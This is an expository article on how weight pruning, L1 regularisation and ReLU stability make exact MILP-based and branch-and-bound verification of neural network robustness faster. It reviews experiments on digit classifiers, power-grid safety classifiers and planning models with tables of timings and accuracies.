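# Weight sparsity and pruning as aids to neural network verification

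## How exact verifiers work and what pruning removes from their task

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network has some property for every input in a given region. Proofs are attractive for avionics or medical software because they cover all of these inputs, while a test checks only one. The property researchers study most is robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to an image. Programs called exact verifiers can always determine whether a property holds if given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

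One way to make verification faster is to change the network rather than the verifier. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, and it was first used to reduce the memory and computation that networks need. A pruned network might also be faster to verify, and researchers have tried this since the late 2010s. Whether it works depends on which steps take the verifier the most time.

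### The robustness question

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If g is the weighted sum plus bias, called the pre-activation, then the neuron's output is h = max(0, g). The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

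Let x be an input with correct class c, and let ε (epsilon) be the perturbation size. The network is robust at x if class c still has the highest score at every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. For images, the pixel values of x′ must also stay between 0 and 1. Verifiers usually search this region for a counterexample, a point x′ where some other class scores higher than c. Proving that no counterexample exists proves that the network is robust at x.

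An exact (or complete) verifier, given enough time, either proves a property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster, but it reasons about an overestimate of what the network can output, so it may fail to prove a property that holds. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example for small handwritten-digit classifiers. When the change to each pixel was limited to the same ε, the largest distance that any incomplete verifier in their comparison could certify was less than half the true distance.

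In practice, exact verifiers run under a time limit, so they too leave some inputs undecided. Experimenters therefore often report provable adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the limit. This number can rise because the network has become more robust or, as is often the case with pruning, only because the verifier finishes more often.

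### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Many exact verifiers translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums are linear already. Only the ReLU causes difficulty, because it bends at zero. For each neuron the verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation g over all permitted inputs. If l is negative and u is positive, it adds a binary variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

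- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ g
- h ≤ u·z
- h ≤ g − l(1 − z)

When z = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0, and the second then forces g ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ g − l, which holds because g is never below l. When z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = g, and the first then forces g ≥ 0. The third holds because g never exceeds u. So z indicates whether the ReLU is on or off, and the constraints reproduce the neuron exactly.

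Many neurons can be encoded with a plain equation and no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is stably active and h = g throughout the region. If u ≤ 0, it is stably inactive and h = 0. A neuron that can be on for some permitted inputs and off for others is unstable. Stability depends on the region, so a neuron may be stable around one image and unstable around another. A verifier must also treat a neuron as unstable when its bounds are too loose to prove it stable.

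The bounds matter even for neurons that stay unstable, because l and u appear as coefficients in the constraints. If a solver relaxes z to allow any value between 0 and 1, the permitted pairs (g, h) fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), while the true ReLU occupies only two of its edges. Wider bounds enlarge the triangle and make the approximation worse. Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. On one convolutional digit classifier, the mean time per input rose from 3.52 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

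They also split that time into build time, which the verifier spends bounding the neurons and writing down the MILP, and solve time, which the solver then needs to solve it. The unmodified verifier first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst cases from the previous layer, and solves a linear program for a tighter bound only if the neuron's sign is still uncertain. Build time was 3.44 of its 3.52 seconds on this network, so a change to the network that shortened only the solve time would have helped little, though this is not true of every network.

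### Branch and bound

Relaxing every binary variable turns the MILP into a linear program (LP), which solvers handle quickly. The LP's optimum is a lower bound on the margin by which class c beats a rival class. If this bound is positive for every rival, the proof is complete without branching.

If it is not, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one in which g ≥ 0 and one in which g ≤ 0. In each, the neuron is linear, its triangle shrinks to a line segment, and the bounds on later neurons may tighten. The verifier computes a new limit for each subproblem, discards any it has now proved, and splits the rest again, a process called branch and bound. Zhou, Brix and colleagues explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) that once no unstable neurons are left to split, any subproblem with a negative limit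 yields a counterexample, so the process must end.

Each unstable neuron is either on or off, so k of them allow up to 2^k combinations, or 1,024 for ten neurons. The digit classifier just mentioned had about 121 unstable neurons per input, which allow up to about 10^36 combinations. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that always ran in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) attributes the NP-completeness result to the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier.

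Typical inputs take far less work than the worst case, though. On that same classifier, the solver settled more than 95% of the test inputs without branching, and the hardest input took 1,387 subproblems. A good bound near the top of the search tree rules out a very large number of combinations at once.

What does predict the time is the number of unstable neurons, far better than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues verified these three classifiers at ε = 0.1:

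| Classifier and training | ReLUs in total | Unstable on average | Mean time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |

Certified training minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, while adversarial training uses examples generated by an attack. The first two networks have the same architecture, and the third is ten times larger than the second but faster to verify. The comparison is imperfect because the verifier could also rule out more rival classes in advance for the networks with certified training.

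In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Relusplitter, a benchmark that takes a network and a property and makes the property harder to verify. It makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes.

### What pruning can take out of the problem

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. There are several ways to raise it.

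L1 regularization adds λ·Σ|w|, a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values, to the training loss. This pulls each weight towards zero with the same strength however small it already is, so many weights end up very close to zero. Magnitude pruning acts on a trained network and sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, up to a fixed fraction either of each layer or of the whole network. Neuron pruning deletes whole neurons and all their connections. After either kind of pruning, one can fine-tune the network, training it a little further to recover lost accuracy. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, call magnitude pruning "unreasonably effective" at moderate rates, given how crude it is.

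These operations touch different parts of the MILP.

| Part of the MILP | Setting a weight to zero | Deleting a neuron | L1 penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero coefficients | One fewer | All its incoming and outgoing weights go | Few exact zeros until pruning follows |
| Variables and constraints | Normally unchanged | The neuron's own g, h and constraints go | Unchanged |
| Binary variables | One fewer if the neuron becomes stable | One fewer if the neuron was unstable | Fewer if neurons become stable |
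| Tightness of bounds | Often tighter | Often tighter in later layers | Often tighter |
| Numerical conditioning | Better if the weight was tiny | Little direct effect | Can suffer while tiny weights remain |

A digit classifier with 784 input pixels and one hidden layer of 500 neurons has 392,000 weights in its first layer, but its MILP encoding can contain at most 500 binary variables. Zeroing 90% of those weights removes 352,800 coefficients but does not by itself remove any binary variables.

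Pruning weights may speed up exact verification. The solver works through a linear program at every subproblem, and it stores and processes only the non-zero coefficients, so having fewer of them saves work throughout the search. Pham and colleagues make the general observation that sparser optimization models tend to solve faster. They cite Say and colleagues, who removed about 20% of a network's parameters and significantly cut the running time of an optimization model built around it.

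Pruning could also improve numerical conditioning. Solvers compute with rounded numbers and accept small errors, which are harder to control when coefficients range from very large to very small. A weight of 0.00001 has almost no effect on the classification but appears in the same equation as weights near 1. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that zeroing tiny weights could shorten verification both by improving conditioning and by making the MILP smaller.

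### Two neurons worked by hand

Third, pruning can tighten bounds, which sometimes removes a binary variable. For example, let two inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1].

Neuron A has the pre-activation x1 + 0.1·x2 + 1.05, which ranges from −1 − 0.1 + 1.05 = −0.05 to 2.15, so the neuron is unstable. The pre-activation is negative only in a thin corner that makes up about 0.3% of the input square, but the exact verifier still needs a binary variable to handle it. Pruning the 0.1 weight changes the range to [0.05, 2.05]. The neuron is then stably active, so h equals g and the verifier no longer needs the binary variable.

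Neuron B has the pre-activation 0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2 + 0.2, with range [−1.2, 1.6]. Dropping the −0.6 weight, a much bigger change, narrows the range to [−0.6, 1.0]. The new range still straddles zero, so the verifier still needs a binary variable for the neuron. However, the triangle in the relaxed problem shrinks from an area of 0.96 to 0.30, and this tighter relaxation can reduce branching, although neuron B may still need a split.

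When every input coordinate can move by up to ε, each weight w_j can shift a first-layer neuron's pre-activation by up to ε·|w_j|. In the worst case all these shifts have the same sign, so the pre-activation can move up or down from its unperturbed value by as much as ε times the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values). Limits on legal pixel values can narrow this range a little. The neuron is unstable exactly when its unperturbed pre-activation is closer to zero than ε times the L1 norm. L1 regularization penalizes this same norm, which is a reason to expect it to help a verifier even before any weight reaches zero.

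But removing a weight also shifts the centre of a neuron's pre-activation range whenever the corresponding input is not zero, which can make a stable neuron unstable. For example, with input (0.8, 0.8) and ε = 0.1, a neuron with pre-activation 0.5·x1 + 0.3·x2 − 0.4 has the range [0.16, 0.32] and is stably active. Removing the 0.3 weight narrows the range to [−0.05, 0.05], but the neuron becomes unstable and the MILP gains a binary variable. Fine-tuning changes the remaining weights and biases, so it can also make neurons stable or unstable.

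In later layers the rule gives only an estimate. Interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer because the inputs vary independently, but the outputs of a layer generally do not. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, with both inputs again in [−1, 1]. The sum y1 + y2 equals 2·x1, so it stays within [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic returns [−4, 4]. Fewer and smaller weights reduce this kind of overestimate, though the true range may widen when pruning removes one of two terms that cancelled each other.

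A pruned network is a different function from the original, so a proof about the pruned network does not cover the original. For example, the claim that neuron A's output is always at least 0.02 is true of the pruned neuron, whose output never falls below 0.05, but false of the original, which outputs 0 at x1 = x2 = −1. The proof is still useful if the pruned network is the one to be deployed, but it does not help certify the original. There are two partial workarounds. Removing provably stable neurons can leave the output unchanged, and a counterexample from a pruned copy can be worth testing on the original.

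### Which verifiers lead now, and what scattered zeros are worth to them

Most pruning experiments used MILP or similar solvers, and the field has since moved on from them. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and scores are then rescaled so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) won that year, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In July 2026 α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points on the main track. Vibecheck, a newcomer that a Stony Brook University team produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6. PyRAT scored 1,813.6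 and NeuralSAT 1,725.5.

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation does not use the LP solver. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and passes these through the layers. This gives each output a lower bound that is a linear function of the input, which the half-width rule then turns into a numerical bound. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, α,β-CROWN does this for thousands of subproblems at once, as batches of matrix multiplications.

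In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) used Gurobi, a leading commercial LP solver, to tighten bounds in the α,β-CROWN search and compared it with their own GPU routine. The bounds were similarly accurate, but Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when stopped after ten iterations, while the GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds.

α,β-CROWN still uses MILP for smaller networks, and Vibecheck includes it among its methods. Exact verifiers still leave some questions unsettled, which leaves room for pruning to help. On six image classifiers with certified training, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it failed to settle 14% of the questions on one of the networks.

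Scattered zeros, however, probably save a GPU verifier less time than they save an LP solver. A GPU multiplies matrices as dense blocks, where multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Skipping the zeros requires special code that tracks the positions of the non-zero values. The fastest circuits on the chip, the tensor cores, can skip zeros only in a fixed pattern of two non-zero values in every four. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that at around 50% scattered zeros, all earlier code for skipping them was slower than ordinary dense multiplication, while their own method is faster.

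α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes PyTorch's support for fast GPU computation with scattered zeros as limited and often dependent on custom code. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that even purpose-built hardware could not make networks with scattered zeros as efficient as dense ones.

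Verifiers do exploit another kind of zero, which arises in blocks during bound propagation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reported that general libraries could not use these zeros and introduced custom GPU code that could. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* that a neuron's bounds typically refer to all the neurons of one layer and none of another, so whole blocks of the matrices are empty. They designed a storage format for this pattern. Without the format and accompanying code optimizations, their verifiers ran 30 times slower on average. Magnitude pruning puts zeros at arbitrary positions and would not produce such blocks.

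This is an inference from how the programs compute, and it has weaknesses. Lu and colleagues timed language models, which tolerate only moderate pruning. The small classifiers in verification experiments can often lose 90% of their weights or more, and special code for sparse matrices does better when few entries remain. The argument also doesn't address the effect on neuron A. If dropping a weight makes a neuron stable, a GPU verifier has one fewer neuron to split, however long its multiplications take. Deleting whole neurons also leaves smaller dense matrices, which any GPU can multiply faster without special code.

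## Zeroing small weights in a trained network

Tjeng and colleagues tried magnitude pruning on the network that was hardest for their MILP verifier, a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had trained it to resist perturbations of up to ε = 0.1.

The verifier took 312 seconds per image on average for this small network, almost seven times as long as for the large convolutional classifier described earlier, although both had about 300 unstable neurons per image. This is probably because the verifier could rule out nearly seven of the nine rival classes in advance for the convolutional network, but none for the small one. Half the images required no more than 39 subproblems, but the hardest tenth required more than 17,000 each. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, the solver left 16.45% of the test images undecided.

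### The digit classifier

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of this network's weights were close to zero. In each layer they zeroed a chosen fraction of the weights, smallest first, and multiplied the rest by a constant to keep the layer's L1 norm the same. They did not retrain the network. They zeroed 25% of the 5,000 output-layer weights in every sparse version and varied only the fraction zeroed in the first layer.

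| First-layer weights zeroed | Test error | Bounds on adversarial error | Mean time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 4.22% | 14.60–25.25% | 196.0 s | 10.65% |
| 80% | 4.22% | 15.03–18.26% | 69.7 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 4.93% | 17.97–18.76% | 22.2 s | 0.79% |

At 90% sparsity the mean time is 14 times shorter, and this understates the gain because the solver reached its time limit on the hardest images. These images account for about 197 seconds of the original mean of 312 seconds. Among the images the solver finished, the mean fell from about 138 seconds to about 13.

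The cost in ordinary accuracy is tiny up to 80%, at four extra mistakes in 10,000 images. At 90% it is 75 extra mistakes.

Tjeng and colleagues got similar times and test errors without the rescaling. This makes sense because multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same constant stretches its pre-activation range but does little to move it across zero. The rescaling can change whether the neuron is stable only because the bias isn't rescaled too.

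### Reading the error bounds

Adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some perturbation within ε. The lower bound counts only the images for which the verifier found a failure. The upper bound also counts as failures all the images on which the verifier timed out, so the gap between the bounds equals the share of images that timed out.

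Provable adversarial accuracy, which is 100% minus the upper bound on adversarial error, rose from 69.19% to 81.74% at 80% pruning. This does not mean that the network became more robust, because the lower bound on the error also rose. Either pruning created new counterexamples or the solver now had time to find ones that already existed.

As sparsity increases from 80% to 90%, the upper bound on adversarial error goes back up, from 18.26% to 18.76%, even though fewer images time out. Tjeng and colleagues think the true adversarial error probably increased significantly. They are likely right, but the table does not prove it, because the two networks' intervals overlap between 17.97% and 18.26%. For the two networks to have the same adversarial error, at least 294 of the 80% network's 323 undecided images would need to have counterexamples.

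The effect of pruning on robustness relative to the original network is much less clear, because the original's interval contains all the others. The original would reach the 90% network's lower bound if 361 of its 1,645 undecided images had counterexamples. Raghunathan and colleagues' own incomplete verifier had proved 372 of the undecided images robust, which leaves 1,273 that could have counterexamples. The original may therefore have been more or less robust than the 90% network.

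Someone choosing a network to deploy could still reasonably prefer the 80% version. Its test error is nearly the same as the original's, and it has proofs for 81.7% of the images, compared with 72.9% for the original, even counting the 372 from the other verifier.

### Why the solver finished sooner

Tjeng and colleagues suggested two causes, a smaller MILP and better numerical conditioning, but did not test them separately. They also did not report how many neurons were unstable after pruning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from tighter bounds.

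The saving was almost certainly in solve time, though, because interval arithmetic is enough to bound a single hidden layer and takes little build time.

This result comes from one network at one perturbation size, and the network was a favourable case, since its many near-zero weights prompted the test. A network with more evenly sized weights would probably lose accuracy sooner.

### Power grids

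Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) used the same MILP encoding in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* on networks that classify whether a power grid is operating safely. In their first two case studies, an operating point is safe if generators and lines stay within their limits even after any one line on a given list fails. Simulating every failure is slow, so they trained networks to predict whether a point is safe from generator output and, on the smaller grid, demand.

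They repeatedly zeroed some of the smallest weights and retrained the network until 80% of the weights were zero. For a grid with 9 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), they used three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and pruning lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. For a 162-bus grid, they used four layers of 100 neurons, and the dense network had 99.3% test accuracy. The sparse network made 17 mistakes on 3,000 test points, an accuracy of 99.4%, although the paper's text gives 99.7%.

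| Question for the solver | Dense network | 80% sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| 9-bus: smallest change that flips the label, average | 5.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 9-bus: region around full load always labelled unsafe | 1.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 9-bus: region around zero load always labelled safe | 473.0 s | 2.1 s |
| 9-bus: most wind power with a safe label | 6.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 162-bus: region around zero generation always labelled unsafe | No answer after 50 min | 22 s |

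The speedup ranges from 5-fold to more than 200-fold and is largest where the dense network was slowest. Tightening the neuron bounds by interval arithmetic beforehand did not always help. On the question that took the dense network 473 seconds, it raised that time to 818 seconds but cut the sparse network's time to 1.6 seconds.

Pruning slightly lowered accuracy and also changed the kind of error. Around zero load, the dense 9-bus network slightly underestimated the truly safe region, while the sparse one slightly overestimated it, which is the worse error for a grid operator. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis measured robustness to small perturbations only for sparse networks, so their study does not show whether pruning reduced robustness.

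Fast verification let them repair some of the damage. They searched the 9-bus training data for adversarial examples, found 1,152, and retrained with these added. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, higher than the original dense network's, although the dense network was not trained on the extra examples.

They attribute the speedup mainly to having fewer binary variables, though they give no counts. Zeroing a weight does not normally remove a binary variable, but the explanation is plausible for a network with so few inputs. The 9-bus network has four inputs and 50 neurons in its first hidden layer, so 200 weights connect them. If pruning left 20% of the weights in each layer, only 40 of these remained, so at least ten of the neurons had no incoming weights.

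*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons with no inputs left dead neurons and describes how to delete them. A dead neuron always outputs max(0, b), where b is its bias. One can multiply this constant by each outgoing weight and add the result to the bias of the neuron that weight feeds into. For example, a dead neuron with bias 0.3 and an outgoing weight of −2 contributes −0.6 to the next neuron, whatever the network's input. Moving that −0.6 into the next neuron's bias leaves the network's output unchanged, and the MILP needs no binary variable for the deleted neuron.

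Dead neurons are probably rarer in the digit classifier, because zeroing 90% of the first-layer weights still leaves each hidden neuron in that layer with 78 incoming weights on average.

### Planning with a learned model

Say, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models*, used a MILP for planning rather than verification. They trained a network to predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. The solver then searched for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward under the network's predictions. The three tasks were controlling water levels in reservoirs, heating rooms, and steering an agent across a region where it slips near the centre.

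The MILP contains a copy of the network for every time step, so zeroing one weight removes it from all 20 copies in a 20-step plan.

Say and colleagues zeroed roughly the smallest 15% of the weights. Pham and colleagues report this share as about 20%, but the original paper used 15%. With a limit of one hour per problem, pruning improved running time on 11 of 12 problems, by up to 80%.

The pruned and full networks produced equally good plans for heating and navigation, and Say and colleagues report a loss of less than 5% for the reservoirs. Another of their comparisons suggests a slightly larger reservoir loss. The full network's plans beat a hand-written rule by 15% on average, and the pruned network's plans beat it by 8%.

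They pruned because solvers struggle with very small coefficients, which was also one of Tjeng and colleagues' reasons. They used one large constant M in the ReLU constraints instead of separate bounds for each neuron, so zeroing weights could not tighten those constraints directly. The solver may have derived its own bounds, but the result suggests that sparser and better-conditioned constraints can save time by themselves.

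### Later experiments

These three early studies tested only a handful of networks between them. Later work has confirmed the speedup on a much larger scale. Pham and colleagues now consider it "reasonably well established" that pruning a network before building an optimization model around it makes the model easier to solve.

Lastrucci and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing more than 1,000 ReLU networks. These networks were surrogates, which stand in for a slow or unknown function inside an optimization problem. Pruning made the solver ten to ten thousand times faster, with larger gains for more complex networks. They also found gains with an open-source solver, so the effect does not depend on one commercial product.

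Lastrucci and colleagues attribute the speedup to a smaller problem, fewer binary variables and tighter bounds on the neurons. Tjeng and colleagues had not mentioned tighter bounds as a benefit of pruning. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) explain that tighter bounds matter so much in deep networks because interval bounds typically grow exponentially from layer to layer.

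Pruning counteracts this growth at every layer, and Lastrucci and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks gain the most. This may partly explain why the power-grid networks, with three or four hidden layers, sped up more than the digit classifier, with one. The comparison is loose because the power-grid networks also had fewer inputs and were retrained, and the verification questions were different.

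The finding about bounds applies only partly to robustness, where removing a weight can also shift a neuron's range. The new interval bounds are guaranteed to stay inside the old ones only if the removed term's range includes zero. This holds for an input that can take any value from 0 to 1, or for an earlier neuron that can switch off, but not for a bright pixel that can change only slightly. Digit images are easier than most images because they are mainly black, and a black pixel's range includes zero.

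Plate and colleagues also propose a way to shrink the coefficients without pruning. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's output unchanged. Well-chosen constants give the solver smaller coefficients. Unlike pruning, this keeps every proof valid for the original network, but it does not remove any weights.

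No single sparsity level suits every network. Lastrucci and colleagues found that the best level and method varied between a test function and a model of a chemical plant, and they recommend choosing both while developing the network. Pruning by magnitude was good enough for small networks, but for the largest ones, a training penalty that removes whole neurons made the problem solvable with less pruning. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested that L1 regularization, or retraining after pruning, might make verification just as fast with less damage to robustness.

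## Training with an L1 penalty and then pruning

A year later, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) put the idea of L1 regularization into practice in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They trained classifiers on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, using the small convolutional architecture that Tjeng and colleagues had already timed. They then ran an updated version of the same MILP verifier on these classifiers.

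### The recipe

The recipe has four steps:

1. **Adversarial training.** An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) changes each training image in small steps to raise the network's loss, and the network trains on the result. The permitted change grew from 0.01 to the full ε over the first half of training.
2. **L1 penalty.** The constant λ is 0.00002, the largest value Xiao and colleagues found that did not hurt test accuracy.
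3. **Small-weight pruning.** Every weight with an absolute value below 0.001 becomes zero. This is magnitude pruning with a fixed threshold instead of a fixed fraction, so the number of weights removed depends on the network.
4. **ReLU pruning.** A neuron that is on for fewer than 10% of the training images is replaced by the constant zero. If it is off for fewer than 10% of them, it loses its ReLU and passes its pre-activation on unchanged (h = g).

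After ReLU pruning, the affected neurons need no binary variable for any image. But the step is a heuristic and changes the network's output. If a neuron is on for 8% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, replacing it with zero changes its output on 4,800 of them. If a neuron is nearly always on, replacing it with the identity function changes its output from 0 to −0.4 on an image where its pre-activation is −0.4.

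Xiao and colleagues found that removing such neurons from one adversarially trained digit classifier hurt neither test accuracy nor accuracy under attack, and they considered the 10% threshold conservative. A stricter rule would replace only neurons that never change state on the training set, but even that would not be lossless. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) reports that about 1% of these neurons changed state on the test data.

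### Results on digits

Xiao and colleagues added the steps one at a time and verified the resulting networks at ε = 0.1.

| Steps applied | Test accuracy | Provable adversarial accuracy | Unstable neurons | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 21.99 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 11.71 s |
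| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.43 s |

The neuron counts and times are averages per image. All three additions together cost 23 extra mistakes in 10,000 test images.

The top row is not directly comparable with the others. Verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues tried only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, while the other networks were tested on all 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. The solver ran out of time on 77 of the 100 images, which account for 2,772 of the average 2,970 seconds per image. With a 120-second limit, the average could not have exceeded 120 seconds, so 2,970 divided by 21.99 is not a meaningful measure of the speedup. The improvement is still very large, because the verifier proved far more images robust with a thirtieth of the time limit.

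The baseline may also have been unusually hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues had timed an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture at the same ε, and it had only 546 unstable neurons per image and took 136 seconds in total. Training details missing from the table evidently make a big difference.

Provable accuracy rose because verification became faster. Under a PGD attack, all four networks classified between 95.0% and 95.4% of the images correctly, so there is no sign that the penalty or the pruning made them more robust.

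### What the L1 penalty changed

The L1 penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to a third. Sparsity alone would not explain this drop, although Xiao and colleagues present the penalty as a way to get sparse weights.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) compares two unpruned networks that classify digits, each with 692 ReLUs, one of which was trained with an L1 penalty. The penalty raised the share of weights that were exactly zero only from 0.3% to 4%, but it raised the share of ReLUs that the verifier could prove stable at ε = 0.1 from 27.8% to 73.1%. This reduced the number of unstable neurons from 500 to about 186. With the usual MILP encoding, the average time fell from 1,233 to 435 seconds, and the number of problems solved within half an hour rose from 21 to 70 out of 100.

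The paper attributes the difficulty of verifying the first network largely to its dense weights. That seems doubtful, because 96% of the second network's weights were also nonzero. The comparison is also flawed because the first network trained for 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and the second for 100, at a lower learning rate. The longer training could explain some of the difference.

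The L1 penalty reduces the L1 norm of a first-layer neuron's weights, which sets the width of the neuron's range. A smaller norm does not by itself make the neuron stable, because shrinking all of its weights and its bias by the same factor would shrink its pre-activation by that factor too. The penalty probably helps because the network must still classify the images, so training tends to shrink the weights that contribute little to classification. These weights widen the neuron's range without moving it much away from zero.

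The effect accumulates in later layers. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, writes the width of a neuron's interval bounds as

width of neuron j = Σₖ |wⱼₖ| · (width of input k),

where the inputs are the previous layer's outputs. Those widths depend in turn on the weights of the layer before, so reductions multiply from layer to layer. If every absolute weight in a three-layer network falls by a fifth, the widths in the third layer fall by about half, provided the ReLUs cut off the same share of each range as before.

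### Tighter bounds without many more stable neurons

Work on surrogate networks roughly separates the benefit of tighter bounds from the benefit of fewer binary variables, which the table of digit classifiers doesn't do. Plate and colleagues trained networks to imitate three mathematical test functions, using five strengths of L1 penalty, and then used a solver to find each network's minimum output. The table below compares each strength with no penalty.

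| L1 constant | Width of neuron bounds | Gain in stable neurons | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 26% of original | 21 points | 28% of original |
| 0.000001 | 13% | 15 points | 21% |
| 0.00001 | 5% | 12 points | 11% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 22 points | 6% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 38 points | 3% |

The solve times cover only problems that the solver finished both with and without the penalty, so they leave out the cases where the penalty helped most. Between the weakest penalty and the middle one, the gain in stable neurons shrank from 21 points to 12, but the solve time kept falling as the bounds became five times narrower. Plate and colleagues also found fewer linear regions (parts of the input space where no neuron switches) under the three stronger penalties, which may have helped reduce the solve time.

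Tsay's results support the same conclusion. On one test function with two inputs, an L1 penalty reduced the unstable neurons in a three-layer network only from 75 to about 70, but the solve time dropped from 463 to 16 seconds. The gap between the relaxed problem's answer and the true one had shrunk by a factor of 15.

These networks had to be analysed over their whole input range, and most neurons actually switch between active and inactive somewhere in that range. Xiao and colleagues' experiment used only a small region around each digit image, where narrowing the range of a neuron's values more often leaves them all on one side of zero. That is probably why the penalty stabilized so many more neurons there.

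Even there, tighter bounds may have mattered more than the neuron counts suggest. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* also tests a larger encoding that adds variables to describe each ReLU more tightly. The L1-trained network had far fewer unstable neurons, but with this encoding it was no faster to verify, at 1,120 seconds against 890. One explanation is that the penalty mainly makes up for loose bounds in the usual encoding.

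### What the two pruning steps changed

Unlike the penalty, small-weight pruning left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, at 503 instead of 505, but it halved the solve time and cut the build time to a quarter. At ε = 0.1, a first-layer weight below 0.001 can change a pre-activation by at most 0.0001, so it rarely determines whether a neuron can cross zero, but it still adds a coefficient to the linear program.

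This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that sparsity itself saves time. The verifier had about as many neurons to bound as before, and it bounded them by solving linear programs, so each program must have taken less time to solve. Xiao and colleagues likewise observed that build time depended mainly on the bounding method and the size of the MILP. Better numerical conditioning could also have contributed, and its effect can't be separated from that of smaller size using the results in the table.

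Xiao and colleagues emphasize solve time, but verification also includes build time. The two together came to 101 seconds per image with the L1 penalty and 31 seconds after small-weight pruning. Build time accounted for 60 of the 70 seconds saved.

The average solve time halved mainly because fewer images timed out. Small-weight pruning reduced the share of images that timed out from 13.8% to 5.8%. Each timeout counts as 120 seconds, so this reduction accounts for 9.6 of the 10.3 seconds by which the average fell. Among the images that the solver finished, the average fell only from about 6.3 to 5.0 seconds, but this understates the gain, because the images finished after pruning include harder ones that had previously timed out.

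ReLU pruning then removed 45% of the remaining unstable neurons and roughly halved both times. It cost five more mistakes in 10,000 test images.

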